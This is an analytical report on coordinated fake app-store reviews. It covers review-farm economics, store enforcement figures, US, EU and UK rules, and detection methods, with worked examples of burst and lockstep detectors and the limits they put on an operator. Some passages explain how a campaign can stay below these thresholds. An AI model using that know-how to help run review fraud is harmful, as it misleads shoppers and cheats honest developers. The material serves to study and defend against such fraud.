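# Detecting Coordinated Fake App-Store Reviews, and Whether the Methods Work on AI-Generated Campaigns

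## How app-store ratings work and how they are bought

Apple's App Store and Google Play, the two main stores for phone apps, show each app's average rating, from one to five stars, and its written reviews. People look at both before they install an app, and the stores use both to decide which apps to show first, so a developer can gain customers by buying high ratings and good reviews. Review farms, which control many accounts through software or paid people, sell ratings, reviews and installs in batches. Google's *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* policy bans paid reviews and all other manipulation of ratings or install counts, and Apple bars reviews given in return for payment or other rewards. The trade is nearly as old as the stores. The App Store's first review dates from July 2008, and *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (Martens and Maalej, 2019) traced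 one bought review there to October 2010.

To detect bought reviews, stores and academic researchers examine the timing and text of reviews, the other apps the same accounts have reviewed, and the phones and connections those accounts use. AI language models now write passable reviews at almost no cost, so the text may no longer show that a review is fake. How useful the other evidence remains depends a good deal on what an account has to do before it can post and on who runs the accounts.

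### What it takes to post a review

For its first few months, the App Store let people review apps they had never used, and users complained about the results. Apple began requiring a download first in September 2008, according to MacRumors' *App Store Customer Reviews Now Require Purchase* (2008). Apple still confirms that a user has downloaded an app before publishing their rating or review, according to its *About Ratings and Reviews*.

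Google Play similarly requires reviewers to have a Google Account and to have already downloaded and installed the app, according to Google's *How to rate & review apps, games & books*. Work and school accounts cannot post reviews, and neither can anyone on a phone where some account is testing a beta version of the app. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2017), who present *FairPlay*, a system for finding fraudulent apps, argue that having to open a Google account, register a mobile device with it and install the app on that device makes valid accounts expensive. Sellers therefore reuse the same accounts across jobs, they argue, and much of the research on detection relies on this argument.

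However, the install check proves only that a phone and an app exist, not how many people are posting reviews. Google lets each user rate an app only once, but one Android phone can hold several Google accounts. In *RacketStore* (2021), a study of paid reviewers' phones, Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues point out that a single install lets every account on the phone post its own review. Some phones in the study held more than a hundred accounts.

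Google also guards against abuse by holding new ratings and reviews back, generally for around 24 hours, according to its *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*. If it detects suspicious activity in that window, it withholds all of the app's new ratings and reviews, including honest ones, while it investigates, then deletes those it judges abusive.

### How ratings feed search and charts

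Neither Apple nor Google publishes its ranking formula, but both name some of the factors. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists the number and quality of ratings and reviews, the number of downloads, the launch date, and how well the app's title, keywords and category match the search. Google says it gives heavy weight to popularity in its Top Charts and to relevance to the query in search, and that it also considers user feedback such as ratings, reviews and engagement. VentureBeat's *Apple claims App Store search rank is based on 42 factors* reported Apple's 2019 statement to the *Wall Street Journal* that App Store search used 42 factors and that the company obscured how they worked to make manipulation harder.

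A developer who buys promotion therefore doesn't know how the store will weigh what they buy, which probably helps explain why sellers offer installs and ratings without text alongside written reviews. On Google Play, the effect of bought ratings also fades because the store gives more weight to recent ratings when it calculates the displayed score, so developers who depend on bought ratings have reason to keep buying them.

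The rewards can be large, based on figures cited by Hernandez and colleagues. In those figures, 80% of consumers check ratings and reviews before they install an app, and one extra star can raise the share of visitors who install it by up to 280%. No developer should expect that maximum, but even a small fraction of the increase would pay for many reviews at the prices sellers charge.

### Who supplies the reviews

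Some developers arrange fake reviews themselves. Bell, the Canadian telecoms company, paid a $1.25 million fine for faking praise of its own apps. Martens and Maalej repeatedly saw developers ask colleagues or the client's staff for reviews in commercial projects, and ask friends in private ones. They suspect that most fake reviews, which they define as any that someone requested and rewarded, arise this way. They cannot show this, and researchers can observe only the part of the trade that advertises.

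A web search in April 2017, using 39 phrases related to "buy app reviews", found 43 sellers. Thirty-four sold reviews for money. A customer chose a package of, for example, 50 reviews, named the app and paid through PayPal or a similar service. The other nine ran exchanges, where a developer earned one credit for reviewing a stranger's app and spent it on a review from another stranger. Both kinds of seller used much the same process. The seller posted a request, and a reviewer claimed it, wrote the review or pasted in the customer's text, and sent a screenshot as proof. Some exchanges also paid people who were not developers between $0.20 and $1.50 a review. Of the sellers who answered a disguised questionnaire, six offered negative reviews of competitors' apps. Ten said whether they gave a guarantee, and five of those promised to replace deleted reviews.

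Sellers' lowest prices for a review averaged $3.41 in Apple's store and $1.73 in Google's, and their highest averaged $4.24 and $2.14. An install cost between 33 and 55 cents. Installs made up 86% of the 354,000 orders placed with the one seller whose sales Martens and Maalej could see.

Ten thousand Twitter followers cost $4 in 2013, or a twenty-fifth of a cent each, and the cheapest item on the app sellers' lists cost about 800 times as much as one follower. Martens and Maalej suggest that software could produce Twitter followers, while people had to do the app work by hand because the stores policed it more strictly. An Android rating with no text cost about 80 cents, less than half the price of a written review. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of sellers, but it suggests that the text accounted for perhaps half the price of a review in 2017, or a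 little more, and the account, the phone and the install for the rest. The text's share gives some idea of what a language model could save a review farm.

Developers often reach reviewers through a broker. Hernandez and colleagues describe administrators who organize communities of paid reviewers and deal with developers on their behalf. Marketing firms can also act as brokers, sometimes without the client's knowledge. *Uncovering Download Fraud Activities in Mobile App Markets* (2019) found marketers using paid crowds to hit their download targets and impress investors. It also found agencies quoting different prices for different app markets, which fits the idea that some markets are harder to cheat than others. For *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020), researchers wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps that had appeared on platforms selling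 paid installs. Only three replied, all denying that they knew about the paid installs, and one of them had hired several outside firms to bring in genuine installs. This is weak evidence, because so few replied and a developer who had knowingly bought installs would be unlikely to admit it. Still, a developer may not know what a firm it hired has bought, so a campaign (a set of ratings or reviews posted for one client under common direction) does not prove who ordered it.

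One of the two broad groups of people who post fake reviews is professionals, who keep phones and accounts only for this work. Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues questioned 58 sellers for *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018), asking 44 of them what they could deliver. Sellers on the freelancing site Freelancer said they could write an average of 250 reviews for a single app. Prices across the sites ranged from $0.56 to $10 a review. On another site, Upwork, the researchers found 161 jobs asking for reviews or installs. Of the 533 people who bid on these jobs, 56 won at least one, and eight of those won between eight and fifteen each. Clients often hired more than one person for a job, in one case twelve, but no two winners worked together on more than four jobs. The fake reviews for one app may therefore come from several operators who have little to do with each other.

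The second group consists of ordinary people who occasionally post paid reviews from their personal phones. Hernandez and colleagues call them organic workers, and judged that 69% of the paid reviewers' phones they analysed showed this mix of personal and paid use. Such people are easy to recruit. The 16 Facebook groups where the study looked for participants had a combined 86,718 members, though some people surely belonged to several. Organic workers are also poorly paid. *Erasing Labor with Labor* (2022), a study of apps that pay users to install other apps, treats writing fake reviews as exploited labour.

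Outsiders know less about automated accounts than about any other supplier of fake reviews. Apple says attackers use networks of bots, among other means, to create accounts, manipulate charts and generate fake reviews. The sellers who answered Martens and Maalej all said that humans wrote their reviews, but they had a commercial reason to say so, and a questionnaire is a poor way to detect software. Academic knowledge of the trade comes from people who reply to researchers' messages.

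### What the stores caught in 2025

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that Apple processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked close to 195 million of them, about 15%, as fraudulent. For 2023, Apple reported removing nearly 152 million out of more than 1.1 billion, or about 14%. In 2025 it also rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create customer accounts, deactivated 40.4 million accounts for fraud and abuse, kept nearly 11,500 apps off its charts and hid nearly 7,800 from search results.

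Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on Google Play in the same year. The count includes attempts to lower ratings as well as raise them. Google says its defences prevented an average loss of half a star for apps targeted by organized negative reviews. It does not give a total for ratings and reviews, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the 160 million represents.

All of these numbers count what the companies caught. They do not show how much fraud the companies missed, or how many honest ratings they removed along with the fake ones. A higher count next year could mean better detection or more fraud.

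The little evidence on what app stores miss is several years old and comes from researchers who found the accounts by other means. Rahman and colleagues rechecked 2,664 accounts that they had linked to sellers more than a year earlier and found that 67 were gone, 529 had lost all visible activity, and 2,068 were still active. When Hernandez and colleagues wrote up their study in 2021, 217,041 reviews from accounts on their paid reviewers' phones were still on Google Play. Neither finding gives a current miss rate, but they do show that a large number of blocked reviews doesn't mean that few survive.

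### How researchers score a detector

A detector sorts reviews, accounts or apps into fake and genuine, and researchers test it on cases they already know to be one or the other. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and that a detector flags 110 reviews, of which 90 are fake and 20 are genuine. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fake, is 90 out of 110, or 82%. Its recall, the share of fake cases that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.86 here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low. The false-positive rate, the share of genuine cases that the detector flags, is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%.

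Many detectors give each case a score, and someone then chooses a cutoff above which to act. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate fake cases from genuine ones, whatever the cutoff. It is the chance that a random fake case scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some of these measures depend heavily on the proportion of fakes. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 1,000 reviews of which only ten are fake, it catches nine and wrongly flags 22. Its precision drops from 82% to 29%, while its AUC stays the same.

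Martens and Maalej tested the extent of this with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used facts such as how many reviews an account had posted and how often, but not the wording of the reviews. They kept the number of fakes at 8,000 while adding more and more ordinary reviews. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their other figures.

| Fakes in the data | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | False-positive rate |
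|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.986 | 0.73% |
| 1% | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.822 | 0.971 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.962 | 0.560 | 0.707 | 0.945 | 0.002% |

Precision stays high here, unlike in the worked example, because the classifier labelled reviews as fake less readily as fakes became rarer. This lowered recall, with the share of fakes it missed rising from 4% in the first row to 44% in the last, while the AUC fell by less than 0.05. A paper that reports only an AUC, or only a test on equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, leaves out most of what a store would need to know. Apple let through about 1.1 billion ratings and reviews in 2025, and if most of those were genuine, a false-positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 11 million of them.

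The same paper illustrates the risk of using such a classifier to estimate how common fakes are. Martens and Maalej ran theirs on all 62.6 million App Store reviews they had collected, and it flagged 35.5% as fake. They call this only a first indication, and even that may overstate its value. In the balanced test, the classifier had flagged under 3% of ordinary reviews drawn at random from the same collection, and it is hard to see how the same classifier could produce both figures on the same population.

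### Where the labelled examples come from

All these scores depend on knowing which cases are fake, and nobody has a complete list. Researchers have found several partial substitutes, each of which biases the results differently.

One way to identify fake accounts is to ask the people who sell reviews. For *FairPlay*, Rahman and colleagues obtained 15 accounts from contacts on Freelancer, listed the 201 apps those accounts had reviewed, and then added 188 more accounts that had each reviewed at least ten of the same apps. The 2018 study used the method on a larger scale. Twenty-three sellers revealed 1,356 accounts, and an algorithm added 1,308 that were closely connected to them through the apps they had reviewed. Sellers choose which accounts to reveal, and perhaps reveal the ones they would least mind losing. The added accounts are a worse problem. They were labeled fake because they had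 reviewed the same apps as known fakes, so a detector that looks for that pattern will almost automatically score well on them.

Another way to get labels is to recruit paid reviewers and observe them with their consent, as Hernandez and colleagues did through Facebook. These labels are very direct, but the volunteers answered a public call and agreed to let an app monitor their phones, and a well-run farm with something to hide would do neither. The researchers found regular users through Instagram advertisements and dropped those who admitted to writing paid reviews, so anyone who lied stayed in the comparison group. Although the advertisements targeted the paid reviewers' home countries, 364 of the paid reviewers connected from Pakistan and 57 from India, compared with 56 and 153 of the regular users. Some of the differences between the two groups may therefore come from country rather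 than paid reviewing.

A researcher can also publish a bait app and buy reviews for it. Every review the seller delivers is certain to be fake. But the sample covers only the sellers who took the order, over a few days or weeks. A bait app also has hardly any real users, so the bought reviews stand out far more than they would on a popular app.

Martens and Maalej got their examples from screenshots that reviewers upload as proof of work, which one exchange had left open to the public. Of 60,431 reviews collected from all sources, they could match 8,607 with reviews still live in the App Store. The rest included reviews in other languages, duplicates, reviews that nobody had submitted and, presumably, some that Apple had removed. The matched reviews are useful for training because they are fakes that Apple had missed. But a classifier trained on them learned mostly the habits of one exchange's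 members, 721 accounts in all.

The easiest labels to get come from a platform's own filter. The review site Yelp marks about 15% of its reviews as suspicious, and a researcher can treat those as fake and the rest as genuine. A detector trained on these labels learns to imitate the filter. Its score rises when it repeats the filter's mistakes and falls when it catches a fake the filter missed.

Collecting genuine reviews for comparison is no easier. Martens and Maalej concluded that they could not build a clean set of honest App Store reviews because there is no way to certify that a review is not fake, so their "ordinary" reviews contain an unknown number of bought ones. *FairPlay* instead used honest examples chosen by hand: 200 apps from reputable media companies or with an evident business model, and 315 informative reviews, each at least 150 characters long, of apps on the researchers'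 own phones. It told fraudulent apps from those benign ones with over 97% accuracy. But the selection left out harder cases that a store also has to judge, such as an obscure but honest game with a dozen reviews reading "great app".

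## Fake, automated and coordinated reviews: three different properties

Labels are a problem partly because researchers use "fake" for different things. Martens and Maalej's definition includes rewarded reviews by people who used the app and liked it. Google has defined the term differently. PPC Land's *Millions of ratings and reviews deleted from Google Play* lists fake ratings, meant to manipulate an app's average, separately from incentivized ratings, which real people give in exchange for money or goods.

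In this report, a review is fake if the person it claims to come from did not have the experience it describes or does not exist. It is automated if software wrote or posted it, and coordinated if someone directed it together with other reviews. A review can have any one of these properties without the other two. A rating without text can also be fake, because customers take five stars to be the opinion of someone who used the app.

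Payment is a separate matter, because a paid reviewer may still tell the truth. *Erasing Labor with Labor* quotes a Google Play user who wrote, "I rated it 5 stars to get credits". The rating was bought, but the user said so in the review.

### What the rules prohibit

Google's *Ratings & Review on the Play Store* requires reviewers to describe their own experience. They may not post fake or inaccurate reviews, review the same app from several accounts, post on behalf of others, misrepresent their connection to the app, or try to manipulate its rating. Google also bans incentivized reviews. The Android Developers Blog (2017) defined an incentive as an offer of money, goods or the equivalent in exchange for a rating, review or install, so a truthful review written for a gift card still breaks the policy.

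Apple's terms for customers ban fake ratings and reviews, as well as payment for posting, changing or removing a review. They also ban manipulating ratings or reviews by any means, such as bots or scripts. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* for developers class manipulating charts, search or reviews as "discovery fraud", and Apple terminates the accounts of developers who break that part of the guidelines.

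In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a Consumer Review Rule that took effect on October 21, 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) reproduces the rule's text. Most of the rule applies to businesses, including individuals who sell goods or services. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also may not buy such a review of its own product if it knew or should have known about the misrepresentation. A business can buy a review by giving another review in exchange, so the rule can also cover review exchanges.

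The rule separately bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The law firm KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) explains that offering a discount for any review, favourable or not, is not automatically a violation. Both stores are stricter than the law and ban all paid reviews.

The European Union has treated false consumer reviews as an unfair commercial practice in all circumstances since May 2022. Traders may not submit or commission them, and traders who say their reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews, and paid reviews that conceal the payment, since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep both kinds off their sites. The American rule imposes no comparable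 duty on sites that merely host reviews.

None of these rules bans a review just because software wrote it. The FTC's rule was meant to cover AI-generated fakes, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), but the rule's text does not mention AI. A review breaks the rule if the customer or experience is made up, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google tells developers not to use automated services to inflate installs or ratings, which is also a ban on manipulation. In its section on social media, however, the FTC rule counts any follower, view or like generated by a bot as fake. That makes sense because a like conveys little except that somebody gave it.

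### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case by late December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. On December 22 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. It gave them five business days to describe how they would comply and threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. At that maximum, a developer who bought a hundred reviews could be fined $5.3 million. The reviews themselves would cost roughly $170 to $420 at the average prices sellers charged in 2017.

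More cases followed in 2026. The FTC settled with TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service on May 11. In October the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. *FTC: Company netted at least $60 million* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that the company paid Uber drivers to post made-up testimonials with staged photos.

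The largest settlement involved honest reviews that customers allegedly never got to see. In November the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over several allegations, including misleading customers about delivery times and product reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening. Shein allegedly also suppressed reviews from people who had returned items (Richards, 2026, *Did you order from Shein?*). Shein did not admit liability. If the allegations are true, the displayed reviews would have misled shoppers overall even if every one was genuine.

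None of these cases was about app reviews, and there were only a handful of them, while Apple and Google block hundreds of millions of ratings and reviews each year. In practice, the stores do nearly all the policing. The UK's competition regulator has put some pressure on companies that host reviews. It investigated whether Google and Amazon had done enough about fake reviews, as Android Central's *Google Play Store unveils a new way to filter out suspicious ratings* noted, and both companies gave it formal undertakings in 2025.

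The FTC has become more lenient toward companies that make AI writing tools. According to DLA Piper, it issued an order in December 2025 finding that Rytr, whose software could draft customer reviews, was not responsible for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement. For now, the legal risk of an AI-written fake review seems to lie mostly with the business that posts or buys it.

### Six hard cases

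| Case | Fake? | Automated? | Coordinated? | Most useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user has a chatbot polish a true review | No | Yes, the writing | No | Text |
| A paid person reviews an app they never opened | Yes | No | Usually | Use of the app |
| Users give one star after a public call | Often not | No | Yes | Timing |
| A developer's friends post reviews | If they never used the app | No | Yes, loosely | Links to the developer |
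| One person posts from twenty accounts | At least nineteen are | Not necessarily | Yes | Devices and connections |
| An AI agent uses an app and reviews it for its owner | Depends on whose experience it claims | Yes | No | Behaviour on the device |

A user's honest review that a chatbot has polished breaks none of the rules above, as long as the text stays true. A perfect detector of AI writing would flag it, and a store that deleted flagged reviews would remove an honest opinion. If the chatbot added praise for a feature the user had never tried, the review would become fake, but the text would look no more machine-written than before.

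A person paid to review an app they never opened breaks both stores' policies and, as someone who sells reviews, probably the FTC rule too. The developer who pays also breaks the rule if they knew or should have known that the reviewer had not used the app. But a human wrote the text and the app was installed on the phone, so neither an AI-text detector nor the install check would catch the review. The Uber drivers in the FTC's complaint would also pass a test for being human. A record of whether anyone opened the app would be much better evidence, and so would the account's history if the person does this regularly.

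**The public call for one-star reviews.** Review bombing is when many people post low ratings as a protest. In September 2021, players of *Genshin Impact* who were angry about the game's anniversary rewards drove its rating down to 1.9, according to the marketing blog maf.ad. They had played the game and their complaint was real, so those reviews were not fake in the sense used here. But the protesters also gave low ratings to unrelated apps, including Google Classroom, that were not based on any experience of using them. Timing alone would not have distinguished the protest's honest reviews from its fake ones.

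The FTC rule does not cover unpaid players, who are not businesses. Google's policy forbids off-topic reviews and reviews meant to manipulate a rating, but an angry customer may reasonably want both to report a bad experience and to lower the score. Google says it prevented an average half-star drop in 2025. This implies attacks of some size, because one-star ratings would have to make up a seventh of the total to pull a simple average down from 4.5 to 4.0. However, Google does not say how many apps were involved, how it estimated the drop, or how many of the blocked ratings came from customers with a real grievance.

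**The developer's friends.** Friends who use the app and like it write true, though probably generous, reviews. Google bars people from reviewing apps created by the business they work for and from misrepresenting a connection, but it doesn't specifically ban reviews by friends. The FTC rule requires disclosure when managers get reviews from employees or immediate relatives (spouses, parents, children and siblings), but not from friends. However, the FTC's template gives an example of prohibited conduct in which a company pays employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. A store would struggle to detect any of these reviews, because each friend has an ordinary account on their own phone. If Martens and Maalej are right that most fake reviews start with personal requests, this is a large gap.

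Someone who reviews an app from twenty accounts may sincerely love it, but at least nineteen of the reviews are presented as coming from people who do not exist. A business that posts such reviews violates the FTC rule. An unpaid fan does not, but still breaks Google's ban on reviewing the same app from multiple accounts. Apple's terms allow a device to use content from at most five Apple accounts, so the number of accounts on a phone is an obvious check for a store.

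Suppose an AI agent, which can operate apps as well as write, books its owner's train tickets for a month and then posts a review from the owner's account. The review is fake if it describes how easy the owner found the screens, because the owner never saw them, but true if it reports that an agent made the bookings and the tickets arrived. Google's ban on posting for others might apply, depending on whether software acting on the owner's instructions counts as someone else. Apple's ban on bots applies to manipulation, and one honest review hardly counts as that. The account, phone and install are genuine, so only the way the agent operates the phone might reveal the automation. If thousands of people used the same agent, their reviews might also resemble one another even though nobody coordinated them.

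### What detectors measure

A timing detector measures how far the rate of reviews departs from what is normal for an app. A network detector measures how much accounts overlap in the apps they review, and a device detector measures how many accounts share a phone or connection. A text detector measures how closely a review resembles other reviews or the output of a language model. None of these common detectors measures whether a review is true, so a store that uses them to label reviews fake has to assume something about how honest people behave.

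Treating coordination as a sign of fake reviews assumes that honest customers rarely act together. That is often true, but a bad update can prompt thousands of complaints on the same day without any organizer. A detector that flags these complaints as coordinated is wrong. A public call for reviews can also bring in thousands from sincere customers, and a detector that flags those has found real coordination but no deception.

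A store may still have good reason to discount coordinated reviews that are true. An average rating is useful as an estimate of what a typical user thinks, and a campaign that brings in only the angriest users or only the happiest makes that estimate worse. But a store that removes such reviews is protecting the average from a skewed sample, so it shouldn't call the reviewers frauds. Removing them also risks hiding a legitimate complaint when customers most need to see it.

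This distinction matters legally under the FTC rule. A business that claims to show most or all reviews of the products it sells may not hold some back for being negative. It may hold back reviews it reasonably believes are fake, or reviews that fail a criterion it applies equally to all reviews regardless of sentiment. A filter that treated sudden praise and sudden complaints alike would therefore be less likely to violate the rule than one that removed only the complaints. It is less clear how far this part of the rule applies to app stores, which mostly distribute other companies' products.

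Coordination becomes evidence of deception when it contradicts something the reviews claim. Twenty reviews from twenty accounts imply twenty customers, and evidence that one person controls all the accounts contradicts that. A record showing that none of the accounts ever opened the app would contradict the claim that the reviewers had used it. A sudden rise in five-star ratings contradicts neither claim, so it is better treated as a reason to look for evidence that does.

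## Timing: bursts of reviews and accounts that act together

Reviews carry public dates, so even outsiders can study a campaign's timing. If a seller has to deliver a hundred reviews by Friday on an app that normally gets three a day, they form a burst, an unusual rise over a short period. *A Longitudinal Study of Google Play* (2018) examined 201 apps that paid reviewers had promoted and found that the promotion often left suspicious timelines, as on the fitness app Daily Yoga. Other apps, including the cashback app Crownit, received runs of negative reviews from several accounts controlled by sellers. The study conjectures that competitors paid for these reviews.

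### Measuring a burst

A detector needs a normal rate to judge whether a rise in reviews is unusual. For *FairPlay*, Rahman and colleagues took that rate from each app's own history. They counted the positive reviews the app received each day and found the quartiles, the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the days. A day counted as a spike if its total was above the upper quartile plus three times the distance between the quartiles, a threshold called the upper outer fence. If an app's quartiles are 2 and 5 reviews a day, the fence is 5 + 3 × (5 − 2) = 14, so a day with 15 positive reviews is a spike.

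A hundred bought reviews in one day would stand out on that app. But on an app with quartiles of 200 and 260, the fence is 440, so a day with 230 honest reviews and a hundred bought ones stays well below it. If a quiet app gets no positive reviews on more than three quarters of its days, both quartiles and the fence are zero, and a single five-star review counts as a spike. *FairPlay* records the size of the largest spike as well as the number of spikes, which helps distinguish these small spikes from large ones. A campaign that lasts for months is also harder to detect, because the bought reviews become part of the app's history and raise the fence.

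Honest reviews come in bursts too. A newly launched app has almost no review history, so the reviews from its first wave of users look like an abnormal spike. A bad update brings complaints, and an update that asks users for a rating can reach most of them within days. Press coverage can send thousands of people to an app at once.

A launch or a newspaper article should raise installs along with reviews, so a store can check whether both rose. Rahman and colleagues found that install and rating counts were related across 87,223 new apps. They added two ratios to *FairPlay*'s measurements, installs to ratings and installs to reviews, because they expected bought reviews to distort these ratios. However, outsiders see installs only as broad ranges, and a developer can buy installs along with the reviews.

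*FairPlay* trained a decision tree to separate fraudulent apps from benign ones. Three of the four most useful measurements concerned groups of reviewers with many apps in common, and the fourth was the share of reviews containing words such as "cheat". Spikes in reviews were not among the four. A burst on one app has many possible explanations, but it is much harder to explain why the same accounts would also arrive together at several other apps.

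### Lockstep

Researchers call that pattern lockstep, and *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defined it exactly. CopyCatch is a system Facebook built to find dishonest likes of its Pages, the public profiles of businesses and other organizations. A user can like each Page only once, so someone selling likes needs many accounts and, as in app stores, reuses them across jobs. The definition suits any endorsement an account can give an item only once, including an app rating or a star on the code-sharing site GitHub.

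Under the definition, a group of at least *n* accounts is in lockstep on a set of at least *m* items if each account acted on at least a share *ρ* of those items at about the same time as the others. Each item has its own central time, and actions within Δt before or after it count as being at about the same time, so the window for each item is 2Δt wide.

Each number in the table below is the day an account reviewed an app. Suppose *n* = 4, *m* = 3, *ρ* = 2/3 and Δt = 1 day.

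| Account | App A | App B | App C | App D | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 31 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | none | 32 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 27 | none | 18 | 1 |
| Common day | 4 | 12 | 21 | 31 | |

Accounts 1 and 2 reviewed all four apps within a day of the common day. Account 3 never reviewed app C and account 4 reviewed it late, but each matches on three of the four apps, which is more than two thirds. Accounts 1 to 4 are therefore in lockstep. Account 5 reviewed app A in the middle of the burst but did not match the group on the other apps. A detector that examined only app A could not have distinguished it from accounts 1 to 4.

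With the share *ρ*, the method can still detect a group whose accounts each skip an app now and then. It needs separate windows because a seller's jobs may be weeks apart. A method that examined all activity one week at a time would find these accounts together on only one app in each week, never on three.

### How CopyCatch finds a group

Finding such groups is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always gives the exact answer. CopyCatch instead starts from a guess and improves it by alternating between two steps, keeping the number of items under consideration at *m*.

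In one step, it holds the items fixed and moves the time windows. For each item, it considers the accounts in the current group and any that fall just outside that item's window. It then slides the window to cover as many of these accounts as possible, giving more weight to those that match on more items. Suppose the window for app A starts centred on day 3, when account 1 posted, so it covers days 2 to 4 and misses account 3. Moving the window one day later catches all five accounts.

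In the other step, CopyCatch keeps the windows fixed and swaps items. It replaces an item if all the accounts in the group that match on it, and at least one more, match on another item. Suppose the current apps are A, B and C. Accounts 1 and 2 match on all three, and accounts 3 and 4 match only on A and B, which makes ten matches. All four accounts match on app D, so the search replaces C with D and the total rises to twelve.

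Neither step can lower the number of matches, so the search must eventually stop, though it may stop at a small group when a larger one exists elsewhere. Facebook tries to find every group by running many searches at once, each starting from a randomly chosen like. Its working version also simplifies the steps by centring each window on the group's average time and keeping the *m* Pages that the most accounts match. This version has not been proven to stop, but it settled within a few rounds on a dataset of 3.3 billion likes.

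Beutel and colleagues tested the method by hiding 20 artificial attacks at a time in a simulated network with 410 million likes. They set *n* at 50 and *m* at 25, and the attacks ranged from 50 accounts and 25 Pages to 1,000 accounts and 500 Pages. One run caught nearly all the accounts in the larger attacks and flagged no ordinary ones. It performed worse on the smallest attacks, probably because a random starting point seldom lands in one.

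Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them. The sample is small, and a detector that was right 87% of the time would still score 22 out of 22 about once in twenty tries. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 of the groups, fake accounts for five, stolen login details for two, and other malware and social engineering (tricking the user) for one each. Most of the groups therefore probably consisted of real people's accounts. Acting in lockstep is good evidence that someone directed the likes, but it doesn't show that the accounts were fake.

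### Limiting a group instead of an account

Older limits cap how much one account can do in an hour or a day, and an operator can get around them by adding accounts. *Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks* (Voelker, 2020) describes experiments on services whose members, over a million Facebook users in all, lent out their accounts to like one another's posts. Working with Facebook, researchers tried several ways of restricting access tokens, the digital keys that let a service act for a user, and at one point cancelled newly found tokens every day. The services adapted each time, but restricting the internet addresses and networks the activity came from stopped nearly all of it.

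CopyCatch limits what a group of accounts can do together without being detected. Facebook keeps the settings it uses secret, so Beutel and colleagues give an example in which *n* is 20 accounts, *m* is 5 Pages and the window is a week wide. With these settings, a seller can have all of its accounts like the same four Pages on the same day. From the fifth Page on, no more than 19 of those accounts can like the same Page within a week. Waiting between jobs doesn't help, because each Page has its own window. A seller that used every account for four customers in January would still face the limit in July, but only if the system's analysis still included the January data. The datasets in the paper covered periods from weeks to several months.

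The paper proves how many likes an operator can still place at once with a "greedy" strategy, which means using as many accounts as possible for each customer in turn. With *N* accounts and *M* Pages, the number is (*m* − 1)*N* + (*n* − 1)*M* − (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1). For 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages in the example above, that is 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824 likes, or less than 6% of the 100,000 the accounts could otherwise have placed. Each further account adds only four likes, so a seller gains little by buying more accounts.

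The proof doesn't cover an operator who plans which accounts work together. Working out how many likes that operator could place is a version of a problem Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. The problem is to find how many links a network between two sets of points can have before some *n* points on one side all link to the same *m* on the other. It had no general solution when the paper appeared, and the best general bound was too loose to be useful for realistic numbers of accounts and Pages.

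Beutel and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for attackers to find the best strategy. But an attacker needs only a profitable one, and the defender has no proven limit on the damage. The proof also assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that meets the definition, but it missed some in the tests with small hidden attacks.

### Looser matching across many kinds of action

CopyCatch works for actions an account can perform only once per item. Accounts under common control also repeat actions, such as logging in and uploading photos. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents SynchroTrap, which covers these repeated actions as well.

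SynchroTrap counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then calculates the accounts' similarity over a longer period, such as a week, by dividing the number of matches by the total number of actions the two accounts took, counting each matched pair as one action. If one account took ten actions and the other took eight, and six of them matched, the similarity is 6 ÷ (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5.

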